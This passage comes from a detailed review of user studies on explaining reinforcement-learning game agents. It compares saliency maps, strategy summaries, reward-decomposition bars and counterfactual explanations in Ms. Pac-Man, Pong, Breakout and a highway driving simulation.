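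The researchers acknowledge that they used a single game and tested only one pairing of a global and a local method, so a different way of choosing clips or a different saliency method might have done better. They think a new saliency algorithm alone would not fix the difficulties people reported, because these were mostly about presentation.

The last and most serious limit is that nobody knows what a trained agent's reasoning is, so the answer key rests on the rewards and on the judgement of people who had watched the agents train. An agent rewarded for eating power pills may not respond to them on the screen as a person would. Huber and colleagues suspect that their agents did not, since the maps did not help people see the differences in the agents' goals. They suggest that saliency maps would get a fairer test with agents that differ in something other than their goals. Greydanus and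 colleagues' two Breakout agents fit that description, because they played alike and differed only in what they looked at.

### Whether the findings have held up

The advantage of well-chosen clips has some independent support. Amir and Amir found it in 2018 with simpler agents. Huber's second experiment, which replaced saliency maps with bars showing the agent's expected rewards, had 159 participants after screening and used three new Ms. Pac-Man agents. People without bars were again better at judging what an agent valued when they saw HIGHLIGHTS clips than when they saw random ones (p = 0.002). The advantage did not appear in a driving game, and Huber thinks this is because the agents there could behave in too few different ways for the choice of clips to matter.

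The saliency result has no such support. In Huber's third experiment, everyone saw HIGHLIGHTS states, and the experiment tested edited game images that showed how a situation would have to change for the agent to act differently. Neither follow-up included a group with saliency maps. The evidence on adding these maps to a strategy summary therefore still comes from the about 66 people in L+S and H+S, who saw one kind of map on one game.

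## Why a map of attention does not show a strategy

The Ms. Pac-Man experiment left open why saliency maps added so little, and researchers have offered several explanations. A map marks places in one picture, so it may not convey a strategy, which is a way of acting across many situations. Viewers may also have misread the maps or lacked the time to read them. The three agents may have been a poor test, or the well-chosen clips may have left the maps little to add. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and some have much better evidence than others.

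### Where, but not how

In the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, a region's saliency is half the sum of the squared changes in the actions' scores when that region is blurred. If two actions swap scores, both before and after the blur, the sum stays the same for every region, so the map does not change.

Suppose Ms. Pac-Man is in a corridor with a dangerous ghost on her right. One agent flees ghosts. Another has the same network but with its "left" and "right" outputs swapped, so it runs toward the ghost.

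| | Score for left | Score for right | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleeing agent, ghost visible | 4 | 1 | Left |
| Fleeing agent, ghost smudged | 3 | 3 | Either |
| Chasing agent, ghost visible | 1 | 4 | Right |
| Chasing agent, ghost smudged | 3 | 3 | Either |

The two changes are −1 and +2 for the fleeing agent and +2 and −1 for the chasing agent. Both pairs give the ghost a saliency of ½ (1 + 4) = 2.5. The agents' saliencies also match at every other patch of the screen, so the two maps are identical, although one agent escapes and the other dies. This follows from the formula, so no experiment is needed.

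Squaring also removes the sign of the change. Greydanus and colleagues make a second map for the agent's estimate of how good its position is, using ½ (V − V′)², where V is the estimate for the original picture and V′ is the estimate for the smudged one. A blue ghost that raises the estimate by 50 and a dangerous ghost that lowers it by 50 are equally bright on this map.

The video in a strategy summary makes up for part of the loss, since viewers can see which way Ms. Pac-Man goes. They still can't see how the bright object affected the move. If she runs left past a bright ghost to a power pill, the ghost may have attracted her, or it may have counted against the move but mattered less than the pill. She would behave very differently in these two cases once the pill was gone.

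LRP-argmax, the method in the Ms. Pac-Man study, starts from the Q-value of one action instead of adding up squared changes over all the actions, so in principle the map for "left" can differ from the map for "right". The fleeing and chasing agents above would still get identical maps, because the method starts from the output of the chosen action, and that output has the same connections in both networks under different labels.

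Agents whose differences are less artificial could get different maps, but probably not very different ones. Huber and colleagues concluded from their sanity check that the maps do not discriminate between actions. The method also traces only evidence for the chosen move. A fleeing agent may go left mainly because going right has such a low value, and a map of what adds to the value of "left" has no obvious way to show that.

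*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this weakness in Pong, where each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Saliency maps of deep agents that played the game well highlighted the agent's paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle, which suggests a sensible way to play. When the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible while the paddle kept playing, the agents' scores dropped to the level of random play.

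The opponent's program makes its paddle follow the ball with a small delay, so the vertical positions of the paddle and the ball have a correlation above 99%. An agent can therefore play well by lining up with the opponent's paddle. Delfosse and colleagues noticed this because they had built agents whose decisions they could read as a tree of rules about objects and the distances between them. One of these agents chose its moves mainly from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. After the researchers removed the opponent's paddle from the agent's inputs and retrained it, the agent could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent.

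The deep agents may have failed partly because a screen without a second paddle was unfamiliar to them. But Delfosse and colleagues also base their criticism of the maps on a version in which the opponent stays visible and merely stops moving after returning the ball. The maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle, but they did not show that the agent would fail without it.

### From one decision to a strategy

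Even a perfect saliency map of a decision covers only one situation. A summary video contains about a hundred maps, but they come from situations the agent happened to meet, and many things change at once from one to the next. To learn that an agent goes for power pills because ghosts are near, a viewer needs to know what it would do in the same place with the ghosts farther away.

Researchers seldom check the conclusions they draw from saliency maps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency method and found that 11 of them used saliency maps to make a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour. All 46 claims treated a bright region as something the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed a reason for the behaviour. Only three had any additional or more direct evidence.

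Ten of the claims concern Ms. Pac-Man. In one, a research team wrote that the agent detected two ghosts in the upper right corner and therefore stayed on the left, where it could safely collect pills. The same team wrote that a racing-game agent "celebrates in advance" when the map's bright area moved from the cars to the distance counter shortly before the goal. Atrey and colleagues point out that no experiment could disprove some claims, such as one that an agent in a diving game had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

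The one Ms. Pac-Man claim that was tested shows how maps can be useful. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their visualizations that an agent had memorized positions in the maze, so they put an extra pill right beside a path it had followed in training. The agent left the pill and carried on with its practised moves.

Atrey and colleagues ran similar tests on three hypotheses they had formed by watching many games with saliency maps. They used versions of two Atari games that let a researcher move any object or change any number on the screen. The game then draws a normal picture of the altered situation, whereas a smudge produces a picture that the game would never show.

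The best-known of the three concerns Breakout. Strong agents knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around above it and scores quickly. The tunnel is bright in the saliency maps, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Such an agent should respond to a tunnel anywhere in the wall, but the tunnel's saliency fell when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks to the left and rose when they shifted them to the right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and the paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still did not reappear.

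The agent may well have learned to send the ball through a gap in the usual place. The test is evidence against the general rule that a viewer would probably infer from the map.

The other two hypotheses concern Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player must cover every passage while avoiding enemies. The score display was often as bright in the saliency maps as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. They ran each version 50 times for 1,000 steps.

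All four changes lowered the agent's score, usually because it died early, and some lowered it far more than others. So the agent did depend on the display, as the maps indicated. But the display's brightness on the maps followed almost the same course in every version. For the object-based maps, the correlation between the loss of reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27 across the four versions, so nobody could have told from the maps which changes would hurt the agent badly.

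The last hypothesis is closest to the Ms. Pac-Man study. Enemies near the player seemed brighter on the saliency map, as if the agent were watching for danger. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, Atrey and colleagues found at most a weak relation between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency. When they moved the enemies nearer to the player or further away, the relation disappeared, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04 for the five enemies.

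These tests used agents from a single training method and did not include layer-wise relevance propagation. The researchers had watched whole games, so the tests don't show that the trouble came from seeing too few maps, and more maps of ordinary play would not have helped them much. They learned what the agent was doing by changing one thing and watching it play.

### How viewers misread the maps

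In pilot studies by Huber and colleagues, some people mistook an agent's scattered attention for a sign of skill, because the agent seemed to be considering more information. Its attention was scattered because it had not yet learned what mattered. Greydanus and colleagues also found that a Breakout agent's saliency maps were unfocused early in training and later settled on the ball and paddle.

In the main study, one participant didn't know whether to prefer an AI that "looked" around the board or one that concentrated on a small area. Another said the maps had a learning curve, although everyone who saw them had first read an explanation and passed a quiz. Huber and colleagues think an agent's map is harder to interpret than an image classifier's. The viewer has to recognize what is highlighted, as with a picture of a horse, and also work out how it affects a long series of decisions.

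Mistaking scattered attention for thoroughness probably does not explain much of the main result. People who made this mistake would tend to choose the worse agent, but the group that saw random clips with maps chose slightly better than the group that saw random clips alone. The study's maps were also selective, so they showed little scattered attention that people could misread.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, the survey in which 100 people had to name an agent's goal, provides stronger evidence of misreading. It used four Ms. Pac-Man agents. One earned points for eating pills, another for eating power pills and blue ghosts, and a third for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it survived, so its goal was to die quickly. For the saliency questions, people saw a still map made with the method of Puri and colleagues.

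Participants picked the right goal 22.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four goals. Each person answered four of these questions. Sixty-seven people got at least one right and five got three or four right; guessing would produce about 68 and 5, respectively.

People said they were confident or very confident in 188 of the 400 answers, but only 24% of those were right. For all four agents, the most popular answer was wrong. The clearest case was the agent that tried to die, which 37 of 100 answers described as trying to eat pills. The researchers conclude that people consistently mistake one goal for another, since a map only works if viewers associate the same features with each goal as the network does. That may be so, but the evidence is not very strong. With twelve possible wrong answers across the four agents, random guessing would lead to at least one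 of them being chosen 37 or more times in about 6% of cases.

Knowing the field does not seem to be enough to keep people from reading a strategy into a saliency map. Researchers who study these agents made all 46 of the claims that Atrey and colleagues collected.

### Whether the video was too fast

Huber and colleagues suggest that viewers could not keep track of the maps because the maps changed too quickly, whereas earlier user studies had used static maps. The reading load described earlier makes this plausible. But participants could pause the videos, and those who saw maps did not pause noticeably more often than those who did not.

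Studies with still maps have not had much better results. The 100 people in the goal survey could study a still image for as long as they wanted, but did no better than guessing. Without reward bars, the still maps in the experiment by Anderson and colleagues did not significantly improve people's descriptions of the agent.

Moving maps can be easy to read. The Breakout students in the earlier test learned from a video that one agent relied on hint pixels, which stayed in the same place. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people noticed from the video that the agents responded mostly to the area around Ms. Pac-Man. Speed probably makes it harder to follow a highlight that jumps between objects, such as from a ghost to a power pill and back. No study has shown people the same maps both moving and still, so the size of this effect is unknown.

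### Whether the agents looked at their goals

Huber and colleagues suspect that their agents did not respond to the objects they were rewarded for. If so, even someone who read the power-pill agent's saliency maps perfectly could not have identified its goal from them.

The paper's reasoning is somewhat circular, since it infers what was in the maps from the failure of the people who looked at them. Adding up the relevance that falls on power pills for each of the three agents would be a more direct check and would need no participants, but the paper gives no such totals. Even those totals would not settle the matter completely, because LRP-argmax keeps only the strongest path through the convolutional layers. A power pill that influenced the agent a little less than its immediate surroundings could therefore be missing from the map.

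In a simpler game, rewards do change what maps highlight. Beylier and colleagues trained agents on versions of Pong with two balls. In one version, the second ball was a distraction and earned nothing. In the other, the agent earned a reward each time it hit the second ball with its paddle. They trained 50 agents on each version and added up the relevance of each object. Agents concentrated on the first ball when only that ball earned rewards, and shifted to the second when it earned them too. These totals separated the two sets of agents almost completely.

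The researchers then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the two balls. The agents mostly went for the ball that had received more relevance. So saliency maps can contain traces of the reward, at least when their relevance values are added up over many inputs.

In the same experiment, the agents with the distracting ball kept attending to it, and sometimes went after it, although it had never earned them a reward. A viewer who assumed that agents attend only to what earns them rewards would have named the wrong goal. Beylier and colleagues also analysed Ms. Pac-Man, but they labelled only the agent, ghosts, lives, fruit and score. Because they didn't label pills or power pills, their results don't show whether a power-pill agent's maps would reveal its strategy.

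### Whether good clips left anything to add

Finally, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips may have had little need for the maps, which would explain why maps seemed to help in the agent comparison only when the clips were random. But judging by the published confidence intervals, the maps' benefit differed between the two kinds of clips by only about one standard error, which could easily be chance. In object selection, maps seemed to help more with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips than with random ones.

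The good clips had not given people everything they needed, since their scores on both tasks left plenty of room for a useful map to help. At most, the maps may have repeated what viewers had already learned from the clips.

### Which explanations the studies can separate

| Explanation | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| A map shows where, but not how | Follows from the blur formula; tests in Pong and Amidar support it for trained agents |
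| One decision is not a strategy | Tests in Breakout and Amidar show that strategies read off maps can be wrong, but the readers were researchers |
| Viewers misread maps | Observed in pilots and comments, and consistent with the goal survey; nobody has measured how much it lowered scores in the 2021 study |
| The video is too fast | Plausible, but no direct comparison exists, and still maps have also done poorly |
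| The agents did not look at their goals | Plausible, but inferred from viewers' answers |
| Good clips left little to add | Weak; the two tasks point in different directions |

The 2021 study cannot distinguish between these explanations because everyone who saw maps saw the same kind, at the same speed, for the same three agents. Small and mixed effects would be expected under any row of the table. Only the last row predicts a difference between the groups, and the groups were too small to show it reliably.

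The goal survey used still maps from a method that distinguishes the chosen action from the others. If the speed of moving maps or LRP-argmax's failure to distinguish between actions had been the whole problem, people should have done better than chance in this survey. The comparison is rough because the survey used other agents and gave people one map per question, without a video of the agent playing.

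It is hard to tell whether a map lacks the information or the viewer failed to find it. In the matching task of Iyer and colleagues, pooled answers were much more accurate than a typical individual's, so the maps contained something that most people missed. But deciding whether a map belongs to a clip is easier than naming a strategy, and the Pong agents suggest that information about strategy is often missing from the maps. A viewer could have studied the Pong maps carefully, correctly listed all three highlighted objects and still not known that the agents' performance would collapse without one of them.

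### Maps as a tool for specialists

Saliency maps can still be useful to people who build agents. Greydanus and colleagues used them to look for faults in agents that played badly. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between floating platforms, the map highlighted the final goal at the top of the screen instead of the platform the agent had to land on. In the racing game Enduro, the agent responded to distant mountains and overlooked the car it needed to avoid. Saulières describes a study that compared agents' maps with recordings of where people look when they play Atari games. The maps became more like human gaze during training, and the remaining differences can help researchers understand an agent's failures.

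Atrey and colleagues would accept this use. They advise treating a map as a source of hypotheses and stating each one so that an experiment can refute it. A hypothesis should specify the highlighted objects, what the agent has supposedly learned about them and the behaviour that should follow. The experimenter then changes the game and checks whether the agent behaves as predicted.

Beylier and colleagues use tests of this kind to support their totals of relevance per object. They compared four training algorithms on Breakout. Late in training, about 60% of the relevance fell on the bricks for deep Q-networks and a closely related algorithm, compared with about 20% for two algorithms that learn a policy directly.

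This difference predicted which agents would fail when the researchers changed the colour of the bricks. The two kinds that relied heavily on bricks lost nearly all their score, and the other two played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks, which covered a similar number of pixels, did not measurably harm any of them. Before the change, one of the algorithms that depended on the bricks had scored about the same as the two that kept playing well, so its score alone would not have revealed the problem.

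A similar fault appeared in an agent controlling a simulated human arm, which had to press one of four buttons depending on the colour of a display. The agent relied mostly on signals from its own joints and muscles and made little use of its view of the buttons, which worked because the buttons never moved. Agents trained with moving buttons gave the buttons significantly more relevance (p = 0.009), but they scored far worse because the task was much harder.

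A viewer of a short video could not come close to these results, which depended on ten or more trained agents per condition, labels for every object and the freedom to alter the game. Beylier and colleagues say that relevance alone cannot establish whether the agent uses a feature, which is why they add tests of behaviour. Their totals also leave out relations between objects, such as distances and speeds, which they describe as harder to label. Such a relation can be the deciding feature, as distance was for Delfosse and colleagues' Pong agent.

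## Replacing saliency maps with reward bars

In later work, three of the four researchers behind the 2021 study kept the strategy summary but changed the local explanation. With Yael Septon as lead author, they wrote *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which replaces the heat map with a bar chart of the rewards the agent expects. It appeared as a preprint in 2022 and at a conference in 2023. The chart comes from reward decomposition, which splits the agent's Q-values into named parts. The researchers expected bars to be easier to interpret than a heat map, and more trustworthy because the agent uses the numbers to pick an action.

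### One Q-value for each type of reward

An agent with reward decomposition learns a separate Q-function for each type of reward. For Ms. Pac-Man, Septon and colleagues used four types: 1 point for an ordinary pill, 5 for a power pill, 20, 40, 80 and 160 for successive blue ghosts, and −10 for dying. The four Q-functions share the network's convolutional layers, and each then has its own fully connected layers. For every action, the agent adds up the four values and takes the action with the highest sum:

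Q(s, a) = Q_pills(s, a) + Q_power(s, a) + Q_ghosts(s, a) + Q_dying(s, a).

At the junction from the start of this report, a ghost approaches from the right, a power pill lies to the left, and ordinary pills lead up to a second ghost. The bars might be as follows, with invented numbers.

| Type of reward | Left | Up | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pills | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Power pills | 5 | 2 | 1 |
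| Blue ghosts | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Dying | −2 | −6 | −9 |
| **Q-value (sum)** | **24** | **8** | **2** |

The agent goes left, which beats going up by 16 points. A viewer can see where those points come from: 12 from blue ghosts, 4 from the lower risk of dying and 3 from power pills, minus 3 for the ordinary pills it passes up. So the agent turns left mainly because it expects to eat ghosts afterwards.

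A heat map might highlight the approaching ghost and the power pill, but it could not show that the ghost is both a danger now and worth 20 points or more once it turns blue. A more cautious agent could have bars of 6, 5, 1 and −2 for left, and 9, 2, 1 and −14 for up. It would also turn left, and its heat map might look the same, but 12 points of its preference would come from the risk of dying and none from blue ghosts.

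This reading depends on comparing actions. In the driving game that Septon and colleagues also used, participants saw bars for every action, but in Ms. Pac-Man they saw only the bars for the agent's chosen action, because several joystick positions have the same effect. A viewer of the cautious agent would therefore see only 6, 5, 1 and −2. The tallest bar is for ordinary pills, even though they counted against going left.

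Reward bars also don't show where the expected reward is or when it will arrive. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) adds the timing by further splitting each type of reward according to how many steps ahead the agent expects it.

How far the bars describe the agent's real future depends on a detail of training. After each move, the program corrects the value for each type of reward c towards

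r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a*),

where r_c is the reward of that type just received and a* is the next action. If a* is the action with the highest sum, the bars forecast what the agent will earn by playing as it does. The program could instead pick a* separately for each type. The pill bar would then forecast the pills that an agent chasing only pills would eat, and the ghost bar the ghosts that an agent chasing only ghosts would eat. Nobody can do both at once, so the sum would be too high. Septon and colleagues write that their update uses each Q-function individually, which leaves open which version they chose.

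Reward decomposition has to be part of the agent from the start of training, so it can't be added to a finished deep Q-network the way a saliency map can. It seems to do little harm to performance. In the driving game, an agent with separate Q-functions earned an average reward of 39, against 38 for an ordinary one. The reward also has to consist of parts that mean something to a viewer. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite a reward function's code so that it returns several named components. This would not help much in a game like chess if the only reward came for winning.

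### The experiment

Septon and colleagues tested the bars in Ms. Pac-Man and in Highway, a simulation in which the agent steers a car through traffic on a four-lane road. The Highway agents earned points for three kinds of behaviour and lost 3 points for crashing.

| Highway agent | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Driving in the right-most lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
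| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The three Ms. Pac-Man agents differed in how training weighted each type of reward. One had equal weights, one had a weight of 1 for power pills and 0.01 for everything else, and one had a weight of 10 for blue ghosts and at most 0.1 for everything else.

The researchers recruited 164 people for each game through Amazon Mechanical Turk. After screening, 127 remained for Highway and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man. As in the 2021 design, the four groups saw random or HIGHLIGHTS summaries, with or without the local explanation. Summaries covered five moments in Ms. Pac-Man and eight in Highway.

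People without bars watched videos of these moments. People with bars saw a still picture of each chosen state with a bar chart underneath, because a chart takes time to read and describes only one state. They therefore didn't see the 10 states of play before and after each moment, which the videos included.

For each agent, participants compared pairs of rewards, such as those for eating ordinary pills and power pills, and said which one the agent prioritized or that it gave both equal priority. Random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time.

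Septon and colleagues could not use the training weights as the ground truth for the Ms. Pac-Man agents' preferences. The agent with equal weights concentrated on ordinary pills, though each is worth the least, because the maze has so many of them. The researchers instead judged each agent's preferences by watching several of its full games and inspecting its Q-values.

### Bars helped in both games

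Each of the two groups with reward bars answered more questions correctly than either group without them. In Highway, the four p-values for these comparisons were between 0.014 and 0.018, and in Ms. Pac-Man all four were below 0.001. Even people who saw randomly chosen stills with bars did better than people who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos without bars. In the 2021 study, by contrast, the choice of clips had mattered more than the local explanation.

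HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips only in Ms. Pac-Man. When people saw reward bars, the choice of moments made no significant difference to the overall results in either game, so combining HIGHLIGHTS with reward bars did not beat the bars alone.

Septon and colleagues argue that the combination did help when an agent's preferences were close, and they give one example from each game.

| Share of correct answers | Random clips | HIGHLIGHTS clips | Random stills with bars | HIGHLIGHTS stills with bars |
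|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Furious: speeding up over changing lanes | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Blue-ghost agent: blue ghosts over ordinary pills | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The Highway example fits the argument, but the 95% intervals for the two groups with bars overlap widely (0.34 to 0.54 and 0.41 to 0.69), and the paper reports no test of the difference between the groups. The paper also gives no separate figures for Dazed and Confused, which had the same gap between its two highest rewards (8 and 5).

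The Ms. Pac-Man example is weaker. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips alone did as well as those who also saw reward bars, so the better choice of moments made the difference and the bars added nothing. No group did better than guessing, and people who saw random clips did much worse. They had probably watched the agent eat many ordinary pills and concluded that it valued them.

### Whether bars are better than saliency maps

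Septon and colleagues did not test whether the 2021 study's weaker result came from its choice of local explanation. None of their groups saw saliency maps, and their experiment differed from the earlier one in other ways that could explain their better result.

Septon and colleagues also switched from video to still pictures, partly because the 2021 study had named video as a possible limitation. Saliency maps might have done better too on stills that people had time to study, although the still maps in other experiments did not do well.

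The task matters more, because participants had to say which reward an agent prioritized, and the bars show the expected amount of each reward. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have been "too suited" to the question. The match was even closer in Ms. Pac-Man, where the answer key was based on the agents' Q-values, which the bars display. A participant could score well by picking the tallest bar in each picture, without understanding how the agent plays.

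Saliency maps could be more useful than reward bars for finding out which parts of the screen an agent relies on. Greydanus and colleagues' two Breakout agents scored about equally well, but only one relied on hint pixels, and the maps showed this difference. Reward bars for the two agents might look much alike, since both could expect to break the same bricks.

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) compares the methods by the share of the maximum score that participants reached, which was 37% with saliency maps, 60% with reward bars, and 50% with the paper's own method, edited pictures of the game. These percentages come from three different scoring systems. In the saliency study, ticking only Ms. Pac-Man would score 43%, while guessing would score 33% in the reward bar study. Participants who saw the edited pictures scored 1.65 out of 3 points, which is 55% rather than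 the reported 50%.

Other studies make fairer comparisons, though without a strategy summary. Anderson and colleagues found a clearer benefit from reward bars than from saliency maps in their strategy game. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, the same 100 people tried to name an agent's goal from a saliency map and from a forecast of the agent's rewards over its next 40 steps. They were right 34.9% of the time with the forecast and 22.5% with the map, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

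The forecast did well mostly on the agent that was trained to die quickly. Only this agent expected negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the sign alone, and about half of them did. This agent accounts for at least half of the forecast's lead over the map. On the other three goals, the forecast averaged about 30%. Unlike Septon's bars, the forecast did not split the rewards by type.

There is therefore good evidence, from more than one experiment, that reward bars help people understand what an agent values. Nobody has shown that they help people find out which parts of the screen an agent relies on.

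### Showing what would have happened

Other researchers have since paired selected moments with other local explanations. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. At a given moment in Highway, their program forces the agent to take its second-best action, lets it drive as usual for a few steps, and returns to the original moment. The viewer sees the real car in green and the alternative as a red outline that moves away from it.

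The usual gap between Q-values did not work for picking moments, because a single wrong move on a road is easy to undo and the two cars ended up in nearly the same place. The program instead scores a state by the difference in value between the ends of the two paths, |V(real end) − V(alternative end)|, where V is the agent's estimate of how good a position is. Each summary showed four of the highest-scoring moments.

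The first of two experiments had 115 participants after screening. They judged three agents with the same rewards as three of Septon's agents, again by comparing pairs of rewards.

| Explanation | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Summary alone | 0.31 |
| Summary with alternative paths | 0.42 |
| Summary with reward bars | 0.45 |
| Summary with both | 0.64 |

People with both explanations did significantly better than each of the other groups. A second experiment, in which 49 people used all three local explanations in turn, gave results of 0.40, 0.48 and 0.63. This is the best evidence so far that two local explanations can complement each other. The bars show what the agent expects from each choice, and the video shows what follows from it. The gain from having both was larger than the sum of their separate gains.

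The choice of states also mattered here. When Amitai and colleagues repeated the study with randomly sampled states, people who had only bars or only alternative paths did worse than chance on the less informative states. Combining the two still helped. Septon and colleagues found that, overall, bars worked equally well on random states, but that may not hold for every set of states.

### Editing the picture

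Huber, Demmler and colleagues changed the state instead of the action. Their method trains an image generator on pictures sorted by the move the agent makes in them. The generator then redraws a picture, changing as little as possible, to resemble those in which the agent makes a different move. For example, if the agent avoids the shortest route to a pill but takes it in a redrawn picture with a ghost removed, the viewer can infer that the ghost was the reason.

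Participants saw five HIGHLIGHTS-DIV states for each of three new Ms. Pac-Man agents and tried to pick the object that mattered most to each agent. Those who saw only the original pictures averaged 0.8 out of 3, while those who could also move a slider to the redrawn version averaged 1.65 (p = 0.001). The slider group was no better at choosing which agent should play for them.

The gain is large, considering that the redrawn pictures changed the agent's move as intended in only 46% to 59% of cases. Part of the gain may come from the screening of participants. The researchers removed anyone who never looked at the redrawn pictures, a rule that could only affect the group given them. They dropped 7 of the 30 people in that group and nobody from the comparison group, so the people who remained in the first group may have been more diligent.

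*RACCER* (2023) criticizes such pictures because the game might never reach the state they show. Its method searches the agent's possible future moves for a reachable state in which the agent would act differently. In a small grid game with 121 participants, people who saw these states for moments selected by a modified HIGHLIGHTS-DIV predicted the agent's moves correctly 76.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for people who saw pictures made by the older method (p = 0.019). The RACCER group was no better at choosing between agents. All participants saw altered states, so the experiment doesn't show whether either kind adds anything to the summary alone.

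### Adding safety to a map of the policy

The summary can also be a diagram, as in *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), where each node stands for a group of similar states and each arrow for an action. Each node also has two values, the task reward the agent can expect and its risk of breaking a safety rule. Separate networks, trained after the agent is finished, estimate these values, so the method works with any agent. However, the agent may not have used these values to choose its moves.

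They asked 270 people about agents steering towards a goal while an attacker interfered. Some agents had a safety mechanism and some did not.

| Share correct | Values alone | Diagram alone | Diagram with values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about unprotected agents | 48.1% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Questions about protected agents | 68.9% | 73.7% | 77.4% |
| Picking the safer of two agents | 70% | 84% | 81% |

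Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combination worked best, but in these figures it clearly beat only the values alone, and they report no significance tests. One of the diagram's figures must also be wrong. The paper gives an average of 73.7% for the three protected agents, but its breakdown of 80%, 40.2% and 73.3% averages 64.5%. The values added 13 percentage points for protected agents if the breakdown is right, and under 4 if the average is right.

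### What people liked

Participants' satisfaction ratings were a poor guide to which of these explanations worked. In Septon's Highway experiment, satisfaction did not differ between the groups, although the reward bars clearly improved participants' answers. In Ms. Pac-Man, the group that saw random clips was somewhat less satisfied than the other three (4.93 on a seven-point scale, against 5.34 to 5.39), but people who saw HIGHLIGHTS videos were about as satisfied as people who saw reward bars, who did much better.

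In Amitai's first experiment, the people who saw only the summary gave the highest average satisfaction rating, 5.4 out of 7, but had the lowest accuracy. The differences in satisfaction were not significant. In the second experiment, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination last of the three explanations, though they did best with it. One called it "too confusing". Participants always saw it last, so some may have been tired by then.

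People who saw the redrawn Ms. Pac-Man pictures were less satisfied than those who did not. The published one-sided p-value is 0.996, so a test in the other direction would have been significant. Some participants complained about visual errors in the pictures. Of the four explanations in the goal survey, the reward forecast produced the second-highest accuracy but received the lowest ratings for confidence, ease and understanding.

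## Designing explanations in layers

Huber and colleagues ended their 2021 paper with a plan for a system that would explain a trained agent in layers. It would open with the strategy summary, since summaries had done well in their experiment and give people a fairly good idea of what the agent is trying to do. Saliency maps would appear only when the viewer asked what the agent was focusing on. The researchers expected hiding the maps to reduce mental load but not to help people who misread them, so they also planned written explanations, perhaps delivered by an animated character.

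No published experiment seems to have tested that plan, or saliency maps that viewers open on request. Other studies have tested parts of the plan, and some of the resulting design rules have much stronger evidence than others.

### An illustration with three layers

The following hypothetical interface for Ms. Pac-Man uses invented numbers. It assumes an agent trained with reward decomposition, which lets the interface draw reward bars.

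The viewer first sees five clips picked by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. A line under each clip shows how many games had a similar moment, such as 31 out of 50. There are no charts or heat maps yet.

One clip shows the junction from the earlier examples, with a ghost approaching from the right and a power pill to the left. Clicking the clip freezes it at the moment of decision and opens the second layer, which shows the same reward bars as the earlier example for going left, up and right. A sentence below the bars explains that the agent prefers left to up mainly because it expects more points from blue ghosts.

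A button marked "What did this depend on?" opens the third layer, a saliency map on the same still picture. The ghost on the right is brightest, so many viewers would conclude that the agent is running away. To check this, the program paints the ghost out of all four frames in the agent's input, runs the network again and shows both sets of totals.

| Q-value | Left | Up | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
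| With the ghost | 24 | 8 | 2 |
| Without the ghost | 19 | 8 | 9 |

The agent would go left with or without the ghost. The ghost makes going right worse, as expected, but it also makes going left better. Removing it lowers the blue-ghost bar for going left from 15 to 9, while the expected loss from dying shrinks by only 1 point. The agent apparently expects to eat this ghost after reaching the power pill, which a bright patch on a saliency map could not show.

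### Choose the states first

If the junction is not among the five clips, the viewer never sees its reward bars or saliency map. The rule of choosing clips carefully has the best evidence, because well-chosen clips beat random ones in nearly every experiment described so far, though not in the driving game Highway. Poorly chosen states can also make reward bars or alternative paths nearly useless on their own.

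Algorithms such as HIGHLIGHTS choose states by their designers' idea of what is important, which may not match what a viewer wants to know. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets viewers request the clips they want. In the Highway version, viewers use drop-down menus to set the car's lane and its position relative to other cars at the start and end of a clip, and another menu to set a condition for the part in between. A viewer can ask, for example, for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, ends in lane 4 and stays behind a car throughout. The program translates the request into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and searches a labelled recording of play for matching clips.

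The menus came from pilot studies in which people typed their requests freely. Many requests were too vague for a program to use, such as "The Frog can jump longer" for the game Frogger.

In the first of two experiments, 38 people without special training spent about ten minutes learning the system and then matched requests to clips and to written descriptions. On four of the six questions, about 90% chose correctly from four options. Nearly all mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition for the middle of the clip.

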